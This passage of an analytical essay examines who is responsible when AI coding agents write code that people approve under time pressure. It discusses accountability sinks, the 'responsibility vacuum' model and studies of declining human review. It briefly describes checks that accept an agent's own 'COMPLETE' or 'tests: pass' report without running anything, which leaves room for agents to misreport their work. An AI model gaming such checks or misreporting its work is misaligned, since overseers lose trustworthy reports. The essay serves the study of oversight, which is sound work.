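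Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, who had to keep flying while confused, a reviewer who doesn't understand a change can also refuse it without proving that anything is wrong. Ward (2026), in *The last reader*, imagines a senior engineer's final code review before the company stops having people read code. The change passes its tests, but the engineer can't follow it and can either approve it anyway or ask for a version that makes sense. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, argues that an experienced engineer's confusion is a finding, because it means that the code is too complex, the structure is wrong or the purpose is unclear.

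These differences give the reviewer far more control over a single change than Elish's operators had over their accidents. Elish briefly mentions a closer comparison. In 2015, Tesla proposed that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver approved the move with the turn signal. Like approving a code change, signaling is a separate act, and the car can stay in its lane if the driver doesn't signal. A driver who signals without checking the mirror has little excuse if a collision follows.

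A reviewer who reads a diff may not be able to see what matters. For example, if an agent changes a page that shows customers their orders, the rule that customers may open only their own orders might be enforced in a file the agent did not change, which the diff would not show. The reviewer may then see that the tests passed and conclude that the page is safe, even if no test checks that rule. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they correctly read that a tank was full and wrongly concluded that the reactor had enough water.

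A reviewer also gets no warning that a particular change is dangerous. Alarms were sounding in the control room and in the cockpit, so the people there at least knew to look for a problem. At the shop, the thirtieth pull request of the day looks like the twenty-nine before it. The Therac-25 technician had no warning either, because the screen did not show the overdose, but the reviewer, unlike the technician, can read the program.

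The number of changes a reviewer has to review matters most. A reviewer who has an afternoon for one pull request is in a much stronger position than any of Elish's operators, but one who has ten minutes for each of thirty has lost most of that advantage. Reviewers have enough time only if someone schedules it. They therefore usually have a stronger complaint about the job as a whole than about one approval they could have withheld. In the Uber case, Elish similarly doubts whether anyone should have given a person the job of watching a car that mostly drives itself.

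Google's self-driving car programme acted on that doubt when it decided it could not make sudden handovers to a human driver work and stopped trying to build a car that depended on them. Some people in software now want to remove the mandatory human reviewer for comparable reasons. *The End of Code Review*, a paper Allspaw quotes, argues that mandatory human review of agent-written code "neither provides meaningful assurance nor scales". Allspaw disagrees that agents can replace reviewers, because an agent can always process the code and so never signals honest confusion. But if the paper is right about assurance, a company that keeps human approval mainly to have a name on it has deliberately built a moral crumple zone.

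### Whether anyone knows the right amount of blame

Elish writes that responsibility may be "misattributed" to an operator. A critic could object that judging blame to be misattributed requires knowing the correct attribution, and she never says how much blame the operators at Three Mile Island or the safety driver in Tempe deserved. Her paper is about how the public perceives blame, not how courts should divide liability, and it offers no way to calculate anyone's share. Without one, people could apply "moral crumple zone" to any accident in which they sympathise with the operator.

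A natural reply is that people can recognise a wrong division of blame without knowing the right one. If one of six diners pays the whole bill, the others owe something, even if nobody remembers who ordered what. Vasquez, the safety driver, was the only person convicted over Herzberg's death, although she had not designed the software or decided to disable the Volvo's emergency braking while the software was driving.

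However, one party's fault does not have to reduce another's blame. If two guards fall asleep on the same watch, each can be fully to blame for the break-in. By the same reasoning, Uber's faults may not have reduced Vasquez's blame at all. The complaint would then be that Uber received too little blame, not that she received too much. Likewise, a reviewer who approved a page without opening it cannot escape blame by pointing to an overworked team or a careless tasking developer. Compensation is different, because a court that orders it has a fixed sum to divide.

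A better reply concerns how people reach their verdict. When Tempe's police chief spoke about the crash, federal investigators had not yet published anything about Uber's software or the disabled brakes, so he could not yet compare Vasquez's faults with the company's. A verdict reached that way is unsound even if it later proves correct, just as it is wrong to approve code without reading it even if the code turns out to work.

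The head of engineering at the shop can avoid that mistake without a theory of shares. Before blaming the reviewer, they would need to find out what the tasking developer asked the agent to build, why no test tried a stranger's order, how many other changes the reviewer had to approve that day, and whether another competent reviewer would have noticed the missing check. Asking colleagues who already know about the leak would be a poor test of that last question, because the flaw is obvious once you know where to look. The shop could instead mix the old diff with a few harmless ones and give them to reviewers who haven't heard about the leak, allowing ten minutes for each.

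## The case that approval leaves no one responsible

The shop's inquiry might also fail to find anyone responsible. The developer who assigned the task got the required approval, the reviewer followed the usual procedure, the tests passed, and the managers made sure no change went live without approval. When customers ask who decided to publish a page that reveals their addresses, the shop can truthfully reply that the page passed review.

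Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, calls this kind of arrangement an accountability sink in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*. He described it in a Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner".

In one of his cases, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Schiphol airport from Beijing in April 1999 without import papers. Staff could neither forward them to the buyer in Athens nor send them back. A Dutch government department ordered the animals destroyed, and the staff put them through an industrial shredder. The airline KLM later said that its employees had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies replies, in a passage Sustrik quotes in *Accountability Sinks*, that people who follow orders 99 times cannot realistically be expected to act independently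 on the hundredth.

A company expects something similar of a reviewer who sees ninety-nine sound changes and then a dangerous one. But a reviewer's job is to question changes, while nobody had told the airport staff to question their orders.

Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. An airline's gate attendant who can't give a passenger their seat back can't be accountable for the airline's decision to take it away. The shop's reviewer could have refused the address page, so under this law they are accountable for letting it through, but not for the number of pull requests they had to review that day, unless they could change that too.

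However, the law covers only power, so it would make a reviewer fully accountable for a change they were free to reject but had no chance of understanding. A Working Library therefore adds safety researcher Sidney Dekker's idea that an account is a person's explanation of how a decision came about. On this view, being accountable requires understanding as well as power.

Davies says a sink breaks the link between a system and the people its decisions affect, so they can no longer influence it. An ordinary procedure leaves that link intact. Suppose a customer reports the leak, and the shop adds a test that tries to open a stranger's order. The complaint has changed how the shop works, even if the shop never blames anybody. If customer service instead replies that the page passed review, and the shop changes nothing, the review procedure has acted as a sink.

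### A procedure that deflects questions and a person who takes the blame

Doctorow credits Davies with the term "accountability sink" but uses it differently. In a speech, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), he imagines a hospital that fires nine-tenths of its radiologists and has the rest oversee an AI system's diagnoses at superhuman speed. If the system misses a tumour, the radiologist is at fault because their signature is on the diagnosis. Doctorow calls the radiologist an accountability sink.

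But a patient of this hospital knows whom to blame, so the decision does have an owner. The radiologist is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than to an accountability sink. Doctorow seems to use the two terms interchangeably. He has called the Hearst writer who published a list of invented books an accountability sink, but in *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers* (2025) he calls the same man a moral crumple zone.

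The shop could respond to the same leak by pointing to both a procedure and a person. It tells its customers that the page went through the normal review process without naming anyone, so they get no answer from any individual. Inside the company, the head of engineering looks up who approved the page and puts all the blame on that reviewer, saying "you merged it, you own it".

Blaming the reviewer can help preserve the accountability sink. Once the head of engineering has a culprit, the customers' complaint need not go any further, and the company can leave its tests and workloads unchanged. A company that names a culprit may therefore still have an accountability sink.

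### The responsibility vacuum

Davies writes in his newsletter post *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* that managers create some sinks to protect themselves, but others appear because organisations make decisions on an industrial scale. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) explain how an unplanned gap in responsibility could arise when a company adds coding agents to an ordinary review process.

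Their model separates authority from capacity. A person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to make it and the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker, whether or not they understand it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what the decision involves, what it does and how it could plausibly fail, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it. Even experts lack capacity if they have no time or cannot see the code.

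A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity. In symbols:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

D is a decision, such as merging the address page, and E is any person or other entity that might answer for it. Under the formula, a vacuum exists exactly when D occurred and no E had both authority over D and capacity for D.

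One person with both is therefore enough to prevent a vacuum. The tasking developer would be that person if they understood the page thoroughly and had the right to merge it, even if the colleague's approval was a formality. Capacity also depends on what someone could have done. A reviewer who had a free afternoon but spent two minutes on the page had the capacity to understand it, so their approval would be ordinary negligence.

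Romanchuk and Bondar then compare two rates. G is the number of changes that need approval in a given time, and H is the number a reviewer can properly verify in that time. While G is no greater than H, reviewers can understand what they approve. As G rises above H, they have less time for each change, and once G exceeds H by some factor τ, they have too little time to work out what a change does. Review then becomes "ritual review", in which a person still approves or rejects changes and the approval records look the same as before, but the decision no longer depends on understanding the changes.

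The argument assumes five conditions. Removing any of them changes the outcome:

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Agents can produce changes faster than any fixed number of people can verify them | Reviewers keep up |
| A person must formally approve each change | Some changes go live with no reviewer to answer for them |
| Nobody owns a whole batch of changes | The owner of the batch answers for changes they have not read |
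| The company puts speed ahead of careful review | Changes wait until somebody has time to read them |
| The company assigns each decision to an individual | A team or the company answers for it |

A responsibility vacuum arises only if somebody wants changes released faster than people can read them. If agents produce more than people can review and nobody insists on speed, the result is a backlog of changes that nobody has approved. Ronacher, the creator of Flask, describes several backlogs in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026). The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests open when he wrote. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted contributors.

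### Twelve minutes for an hour's work

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer has two hours a day for reviews and needs one hour to understand a change. H is then two changes a day. If agents send this reviewer ten changes a day, G is ten, five times H. A reviewer who divides the time equally has twelve minutes for each change, a fifth of the hour needed to understand it.

The reviewer may then understand none of the ten changes. They could instead read two properly and approve the other eight unread, which would leave eight vacuums. Approving only the two they had read would leave no vacuums, but forty changes would be waiting by the end of a five-day week.

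The shop could also hire more people, and five reviewers could keep up if each handled two changes a day. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that H can grow with the number of reviewers, but argue that running more agents in parallel can always outpace it. If the agents produced a hundred changes a day, the shop would need fifty reviewers.

An average can make the shortage look worse than it is. If eight of the ten changes are wording corrections that take five minutes each, the reviewer still has forty minutes for each of the other two. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, so most wording corrections should not count towards G. They give merging as an example, but a team can usually undo a merge before the release, whereas the shop can't undo showing a customer's address to a stranger.

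The shop also can't use the model to determine whether twelve minutes is too little. The value of τ depends on the difficulty of the changes, the reviewer's experience and the tools. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data and say they need none, because their argument requires only that some threshold exist. They are right about extreme cases, since nobody can understand a change in one second. But to find out whether its own reviewers have passed the threshold, a company would have to measure what they understand after twelve minutes.

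Romanchuk and Bondar call the threshold a "phase transition", claiming that understanding collapses suddenly, but they don't show this either. It might fade gradually. A reviewer with twelve minutes might understand the form on the address page but not the code that loads the order. They could then reasonably answer for the form, so they would still be partly responsible.

There is some evidence that people approve code they don't understand. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) interviewed people who had used a coding agent. One participant understood the expected output but not all of the code, so they accepted it and ran the tests. Another accepted code because doing the work themselves would have taken too long. The study concludes that giving a person final approval is not enough to establish meaningful responsibility. The participants were using the agent themselves, not reviewing a colleague's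 pull request, so the study doesn't show how often ritual review happens in companies. It does suggest that someone can lack the capacity to review a change that is beyond their expertise, however few changes are waiting.

### Whether more tests widen the gap

A company that has released a serious bug often responds by adding automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when reviewers are already overloaded, adding tests makes the responsibility vacuum worse. They call the effect "CI amplification", after continuous integration, the practice of automatically building and testing each change.

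A reviewer can see that a test has passed much faster than they can read a diff. As test results increase, they take up more of a busy reviewer's attention and leave less for the code. Over time, the team may start to think of checking the results as reviewing. Reviewers then lose their routine contact with the code, which lowers H even though their hours haven't changed.

Romanchuk and Bondar call test results "proxy signals" because they stand in for an understanding of the change. A change can pass its tests without doing what the company wanted. They give two short programs as examples. The first treats a task as complete if the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the result has been stable through at least two confirmations. The second looks for the words "tests: pass" in a report without running any tests. Anyone who relies on these programs is trusting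 the agent's description of its own work.

A test the shop runs on its own machines is much better evidence. If the test logs in as one customer and tries to open another's order, it will catch the flaw in the address page every time, but a careful reader of the diff could easily miss it. Grouping both kinds of result as proxies hides this difference.

Good tests can also save reviewers time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers spend twenty minutes of each one-hour review checking which customers can open which pages. If a reliable test replaces that check, each review takes forty minutes and H rises from two changes a day to three. Whether new tests widen the gap therefore depends on whether reviewers use the saved time to examine the rest of the code or to approve more changes. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that they approve more changes, which is plausible in a company that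 rewards speed, but the assumption needs evidence.

Their definition of verification also rules out some sensible reviews. An engineer who never opened the diff would count as a ritual reviewer, even if they could explain which tests covered which risks and why the remaining risk was acceptable. That engineer could give a better account of the decision than someone who had read every line without knowing what to look for.

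### Who could still answer

According to Romanchuk and Bondar, when a company investigates a failure in a responsibility vacuum, the reviewer points to the automated checks. Those checks depend on the agent's report that it has finished, and the system coordinating the agents can confirm only that the agent followed the protocol. Nobody in this chain both authorised the change and understood it.

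A reviewer who realises that they can't judge a change could still refuse to approve it. If they approve it anyway, then by the argument from culpable ignorance they can at least be held responsible for approving it, though not for the missing check on the address page.

The investigation could also look beyond the merge. Somebody decided that one reviewer with two hours a day should approve ten changes a day that each take an hour to review. That person had authority over the arrangement and could easily have seen that ten hours of review would not fit into two. So even if there is a responsibility vacuum around the merge, by Romanchuk and Bondar's definition there is none around the decision that made proper review impossible.

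The manager might reply that they didn't know a proper review took an hour. If every approval arrives on time, the records show no sign of a problem. This reply is weaker if reviewers have complained or the manager never asked them, and stronger if reviewers have been approving changes they couldn't read without telling anyone.

### Unpredictable machines and many hands

Philosophers wrote about gaps in responsibility for computing long before coding agents existed. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the ordinary rule that a manufacturer passes control and responsibility to the operator by explaining in a manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. If a machine keeps learning, a manual can no longer describe what it will do, so control and responsibility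 don't pass to the operator in this way. Matthias calls the result the responsibility gap.

One of his examples is genetic programming, in which software produces other programs by simulated evolution. This puts a layer of machine-written code between programmers and their product. Coding agents do the same, although a reviewer can inspect the code they write.

Matthias briefly considers having a human expert check a machine's output and take responsibility for it. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He rejects the idea, arguing that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machines.

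This objection does not always hold for software. If a developer needs a day to write a change and a reviewer needs an hour to check it, the agent saves most of a day even with a full review. The objection applies better to a company that wants ten changes a day from a reviewer with time for two, since full review would cancel much of the speed the company wants from its agents. Matthias also lists cost among the reasons experts cannot supervise some machines. But a company that finds review too expensive has chosen not to pay for it, and someone can be held responsible for that choice.

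The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different difficulty, the problem of "many hands", in 1996, and she and three colleagues revisit it in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022). When many people contribute to a computer system, the people who directly caused a failure may not be those who made the important decisions. The problem arises within companies where no single person makes all the development decisions, and among separate groups that write parts of a program. It also arises when programs depend on one another, or when either the software or the hardware could have caused a failure.

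Many people also contributed to the address page. The tasking developer wrote the instructions, the agent wrote the page, other developers wrote the existing tests, the agent's maker built the underlying model, and managers set the pace. Several of these people may be partly at fault, but it is hard to find out which ones. The claim that there is a responsibility vacuum is stronger, because it means that even a perfect investigation would find nobody who both authorised the merge and could have understood it.

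The shop's records of who wrote and approved each change make it easier to trace the many people involved. Cooper and colleagues argue that even in machine-learning systems built from other companies' components, tracing a harm to its source is "an addressable technical challenge". But a list of contributors does not show which of them did anything wrong.

Nissenbaum also warned that people escape responsibility by treating bugs as inevitable or by blaming the computer. She compared blaming the computer to blaming a bullet for a shooting, because the bullet is a cause but has no intentions. A company that explains the leak by saying "the AI wrote it" is blaming the computer. The agent's part in the leak doesn't explain why the shop released a page without checking who could open it.

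### Bad cloth and useful sinks

In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher uses the textile industry to describe a possible future for software. Weavers once answered for the cloth they made. When factories took over, responsibility for a bad piece moved to the factory, which simply replaced the piece. Ronacher thinks responsibility for software might move the same way, but he is uneasy about this and doesn't know how programmers could pass their accountability upwards.

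The factory in this story is not an accountability sink, because its customers know where to complain and get new cloth, and the owner, who pays for it, has a reason to repair the looms. An online shop could also answer for its software as a company. But it can't replace customers' lost privacy as the factory replaces cloth, so it would have to offer something else, such as compensation.

Davies came to think that some accountability sinks are necessary. He told Salon that he had set out to write a book about how terrible managers were, but realised after about a year that a modern economy cannot depend on individuals making every decision personally. People want a judge, for example, to follow the written law instead of personal preferences. He thinks the link that lets people at the bottom of a system reach those who make the decisions is most in need of repair.

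Sustrik, who once worked on keeping Gmail running, gives further examples in *Accountability Sinks*. Academic tenure lets scientists take risks, and venture capital lets founders try a business that may fail. He also describes a 1991 crash at Los Angeles airport. An air traffic controller, Robin Lee Wascher, cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting, and 35 people died. She told her supervisor which plane she thought the jet had hit, and later testified at the public hearings. Nobody punished her. Her colleagues said that any of them could have made the same mistake, given the broken radar, the poor visibility and the controllers' other duties. Sustrik argues that fixing such problems does much more for safety than firing an average controller.

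Wascher was not punished, but she still had to explain what had happened. By Davies's definition, her treatment was hardly an accountability sink, because her account could still change how the airport worked. Google's engineers likewise write "blameless" reports on outages because people are more willing to describe their mistakes if they don't expect punishment. The shop could promise not to punish the reviewer of the address page for admitting that they had spent twelve minutes on it, and then ask the managers why nobody had an hour for the review.

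## Whether reviewers can check what agents write

An hour for the review would have helped the shop only if reviewers with an hour tend to find flaws like the missing check. Research from before coding agents gives limited reason to think they do. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird, in a study that Farrag and Saber summarise, sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft into nine categories. Defects ranked fourth, with 14% of the comments, while suggestions for improving the code made up 29%. Jacek Czerwonka and colleagues later reported that about 15% of comments pointed to possible defects and at least half concerned maintainability, or how easily someone can change the code later.

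These percentages describe what reviewers comment on, not how many defects they catch. If a change contains one defect and seven badly chosen names, a reviewer who comments once on each will have caught every defect, but only an eighth of their comments will be about defects. To measure the share of defects that reviewers catch, a researcher has to know how many there were.

Shane McIntosh and colleagues counted the defects that turned up after release in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Parts of the software had more of these defects when reviewers had participated little in the changes to them, for example by approving changes without any discussion. This suggests that discussion helps, but developers may also discuss changes less in neglected parts of a program, which could have more defects for other reasons.

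Review was often quick even before agents wrote code. A study of Google by Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues found that more than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections, and 70% were merged into the shared code within a day of going out for review. So a fast approval with few comments is not in itself a sign that agents have overwhelmed the reviewer.

### A company that doubled its output

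The most detailed record of what happens to review when output rises is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Developers could use commercial AI coding tools without a spending limit, and by the end of the study period the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

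| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

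For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, the number that people commented on rose from roughly 39 of the 100 to 65 of the 310, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled, so nearly all the extra work went into silent approvals. A reviewer may approve silently after a careful reading that finds nothing worth mentioning, but the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61, and one would expect reviewers to have more to say about larger changes. This pattern fits Romanchuk and Bondar's claim that reviewers have a limited capacity, although He and colleagues did not measure what the reviewers understood.

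Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests attributed to AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. The decline in human review therefore seems to come more from a growing workload than from misplaced trust in agents.

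Fewer human reviews did not visibly increase failures. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The shop would probably repair its address page by adding the missing check, which would count as a bug fix, not a revert. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer at the company rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. Nobody could tell from the records whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

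That study covered one company, which was unusually keen on AI and began to approve some changes automatically towards the end of the study. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in human attention across a wider sample of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, and the rate for those with AI involvement was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on the rest.

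Comments per thousand lines can fall because pull requests get longer, even if reviewers work as hard as before. But finding a flaw hidden in those lines depends on how much attention each line gets. The comparison between the two groups is less reliable, because the researchers found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests, and some of the others probably contain AI-written code too.

### Pull requests without a review

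In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in open-source GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Of these pull requests, 61% had received no review from either a human or an AI.

But many of those projects may review very little code, whether agents or people wrote it. In projects that had pull requests from both, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's went without a review. When an agent's pull request did get a review, the reviewer was often another AI tool. Among reviewed pull requests, 8% of the agents' and 25% of the people's had only human reviewers.

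The difference almost disappears when reviews shared by people and AI tools are included. Of all the pull requests in these projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of those written by agents and 31% of those written by humans. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on humans' pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted most other comments as human review, even remarks as slight as "thanks", so even these figures overstate how much evaluation took place.

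Someone may have read a pull request even if no review was recorded. For example, a developer who works alone can give an agent a task, read the whole diff and merge it without leaving a comment. Some unreviewed pull requests may also never have been merged. The figures are therefore better evidence of how often reviews are recorded than of how many people shipped unread code.

Zhong and colleagues found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Their study covered 278,790 review conversations, according to Rahman and colleagues. At He and colleagues' company, however, AI-written pull requests went through no more rounds than others. The extra rounds in Zhong and colleagues' study could mean that the AI's code had more faults, or that reviewers ask for more corrections when an agent will make them in minutes. Either way, many reviewers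 evidently do send agents' code back.

### What reviewers say about the work

Rahman and colleagues wrote two papers from the same survey of 239 practitioners, so agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation. The paper on trust, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), compares how respondents say they handle AI-written and human-written pull requests.

One question asked about a change with a part that was probably fine but that the reviewer could not verify in time. If a human wrote the pull request, 19.4% of respondents would block approval until somebody had resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% if an AI wrote it. Only 5.5% would approve an AI's pull request and record their uncertainty, compared with 19.8% for a human's. Respondents were also less willing to rely on tests for AI-written code. When asked what most often convinces them that they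 have checked enough, 41% chose tests of the risky behaviour for human-written code, but only 23.8% did for AI-written code. More than half said they needed to reason through the critical cases themselves when an AI wrote the code.

People who answer this way seem well able to resist a bad change, but they were describing their own conduct. The questionnaire also always asked about human-written code first, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. Records from He and colleagues' company show many approvals without comment and no sign that nearly half the AI-written changes were held up. The respondents may also have been freer to refuse changes, since Rahman and colleagues recruited many of them from open-source projects.

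Of the 158 respondents who described AI-written pull requests as harder to approve, about 40% said the code was written without knowledge of the project, such as its business rules or earlier technical decisions, and 29% complained about code that looks right but isn't. The shop's address page has both faults.

In the other paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues call one reason for the extra effort "reviewability debt". This is the work that falls on reviewers when a pull request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unclear. At the shop, the tasking developer might describe the change as "customers can now correct their address" without saying which customers may open which orders. The reviewer then has to work out the rule before checking whether the page follows it. One respondent thought it unfair if AI "saves the author ten minutes and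 costs the reviewer an hour".

Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. But reviewability debt is an interpretation of their answers. Rahman and colleagues didn't measure how many minutes a poor description adds to a review or how many defects follow from it. The idea is still useful for assigning blame, because it suggests that a reviewer can run out of time because of what the developer who gave the agent the task left out, as well as because of a manager's schedule.

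In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who run agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the interviewers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They still found agents' code difficult to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

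A colleague who only approves the pull request has just the last of those four opportunities. If a developer who planned the change with the agent finds the code hard to follow, the colleague is unlikely to find it easier. The interviewees were also heavy users at well-resourced organisations, so less experienced developers may struggle more.

Checking can also be tiring. Programmers using an earlier version of Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions, according to a study cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Guangrui Fan and three colleagues ran experiments on this burden. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, credits them with separating the effects of an assistant's interface, measuring the hidden work of verification and linking that work to stress and fatigue. Both studies concern people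 who used an assistant while writing code themselves. If reviewing agents' pull requests has the same effect, the shop's reviewer will check the thirtieth of the day less well than the first, and an average of ten minutes each will overstate how much they can check by evening.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. A reviewer of an agent's code shows this bias only if they would have checked the same code more carefully had a person written it. Missing a flaw does not by itself show the bias, since people miss flaws in each other's code too. An experiment can test for the bias by showing different people the same code and telling only some of them that an AI wrote it.

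Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers each to decide whether to accept a proposed code revision. Some of the revisions were wrong. Singh and colleagues varied the complexity of the code and whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did. Developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

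That result counts against the idea that programmers defer to AI authors in particular, and it supports the simpler explanation that difficult code is hard to check. But a single revision is much smaller than most pull requests, and the developers had no queue of other revisions to review.

Knowing that an AI wrote the code can make people more careful. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang and colleagues gave 28 students faulty Copilot code to repair. Those who knew an AI had written it did better. They also seemed to trace connections through the code more often, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

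*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) provides stronger evidence of automation bias. Rosalia Tufano and colleagues had 29 experts review programs, some with an AI-written review as a starting point and some without. Experts who had the AI's review concentrated on the places it pointed to instead of searching elsewhere. They reported more minor problems than the others but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

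AI reviewers have improved much since 2024 and now point to more of the right places. But a person who follows the AI's comments still tends to miss what the AI missed. For example, if an AI reviewer comments on how the shop's new form handles postcodes, the colleague may study the form but not check who can open the page.

In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether an AI's comments on a pull request are valid, and 79% said they use AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Checking the AI's comments helps reviewers catch false alarms, but it doesn't help them find problems the AI didn't mention.

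This makes the rise of AI reviews at He and colleagues' company hard to interpret. Human comments became rarer as AI reviews spread to most pull requests. Reviewers may have trusted the AI too much, sensibly left routine problems to it, or had too much to read. *Level Up!* offers some support for the last explanation, since its interviews suggest that growing numbers of pull requests lead teams to adopt AI review.

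### How well AI reviewers do

Researchers can measure an AI reviewer's accuracy by planting defects and counting how many it catches. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports such a test on software for analysing astronomical data, with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, and the other 47 went to an AI reviewer. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of them, so one of the 65 defects got through in the best case.

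Models that caught more defects also raised more false alarms. Of the 69 sound changes, the models wrongly rejected between none and 40. A team that chose the strictest model would have to investigate many false alarms and might start to dismiss its warnings. The most lenient model would waste less of the team's time but miss more defects.

AI reviewers do worse when the code breaks a rule that appears nowhere in it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests with five functions, each with one planted bug. In one set, the functions broke only the conventions of a particular trade, such as how an insurer calculates the premium for part of a year. AI reviewers caught some of these bugs every time and others never. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a different concern and declared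 the method correct. Five functions are too few to show how common such misses are, but they show the kind of mistake that a company still needs someone who knows the business to catch.

The shop's leak is probably not of that kind. Web developers have known for decades that a page must check whether a record belongs to the person requesting it, and a good AI reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing a missing check. It might well do better than a person with ten minutes. Neither set of tests shows whether AI or human reviewers are better in general, because that would require giving people the same defects and a realistic amount of time.

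Many companies already rely on agents to review code the agents wrote themselves, according to the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported. The survey's sponsor benefits if the practice looks normal, so the exact figure calls for some caution. An agent reviewing its own code may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a defect, which is a reason to have a different model or a person review it.

### If agents' code fails no more often than people's

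Reviewers missed defects long before agents existed. If agents' code has no more defects than people's, then one that slips through may be an ordinary miss. Defenders of the ownership rule therefore can't infer from the shop's leak that the reviewer was careless, nor can critics infer that the reviewer had too much to do.

The evidence on defects is mixed. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) applied automatic code checkers to code written by people and by several AI models. They flagged 429,247 problems in the human-written Python code, more than in the code from ChatGPT and DeepSeek but fewer than the 574,916 in Qwen's. Many of these were matters of style. Without certain very common warnings, the human total fell to about 227,000, close to ChatGPT's, so the ranking depends heavily on what counts as a defect.

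*AIRA* (2026), by contrast, found 415 serious problems in 955 files attributed to AI and 231 in the same number of human-written files. It mostly looks for places where a program carries on after an error instead of reporting it. Such code is especially troublesome for reviewers because nothing visibly fails. But its designers built the method to find the mistakes they expected of AI, so it may overlook mistakes that people make more often. Neither study would necessarily have caught the shop's flaw, since a page can be tidy and handle every error properly while showing a stranger's address.

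The steady share of reverts at He and colleagues' company is better evidence for the objection because it concerns code that people used, but it does not show that reviewers were coping. Agents might have been writing better code while reviewers caught a smaller share of its defects, and the two changes could have cancelled out. To separate them, we would need to know how many defects each pull request contained before review.

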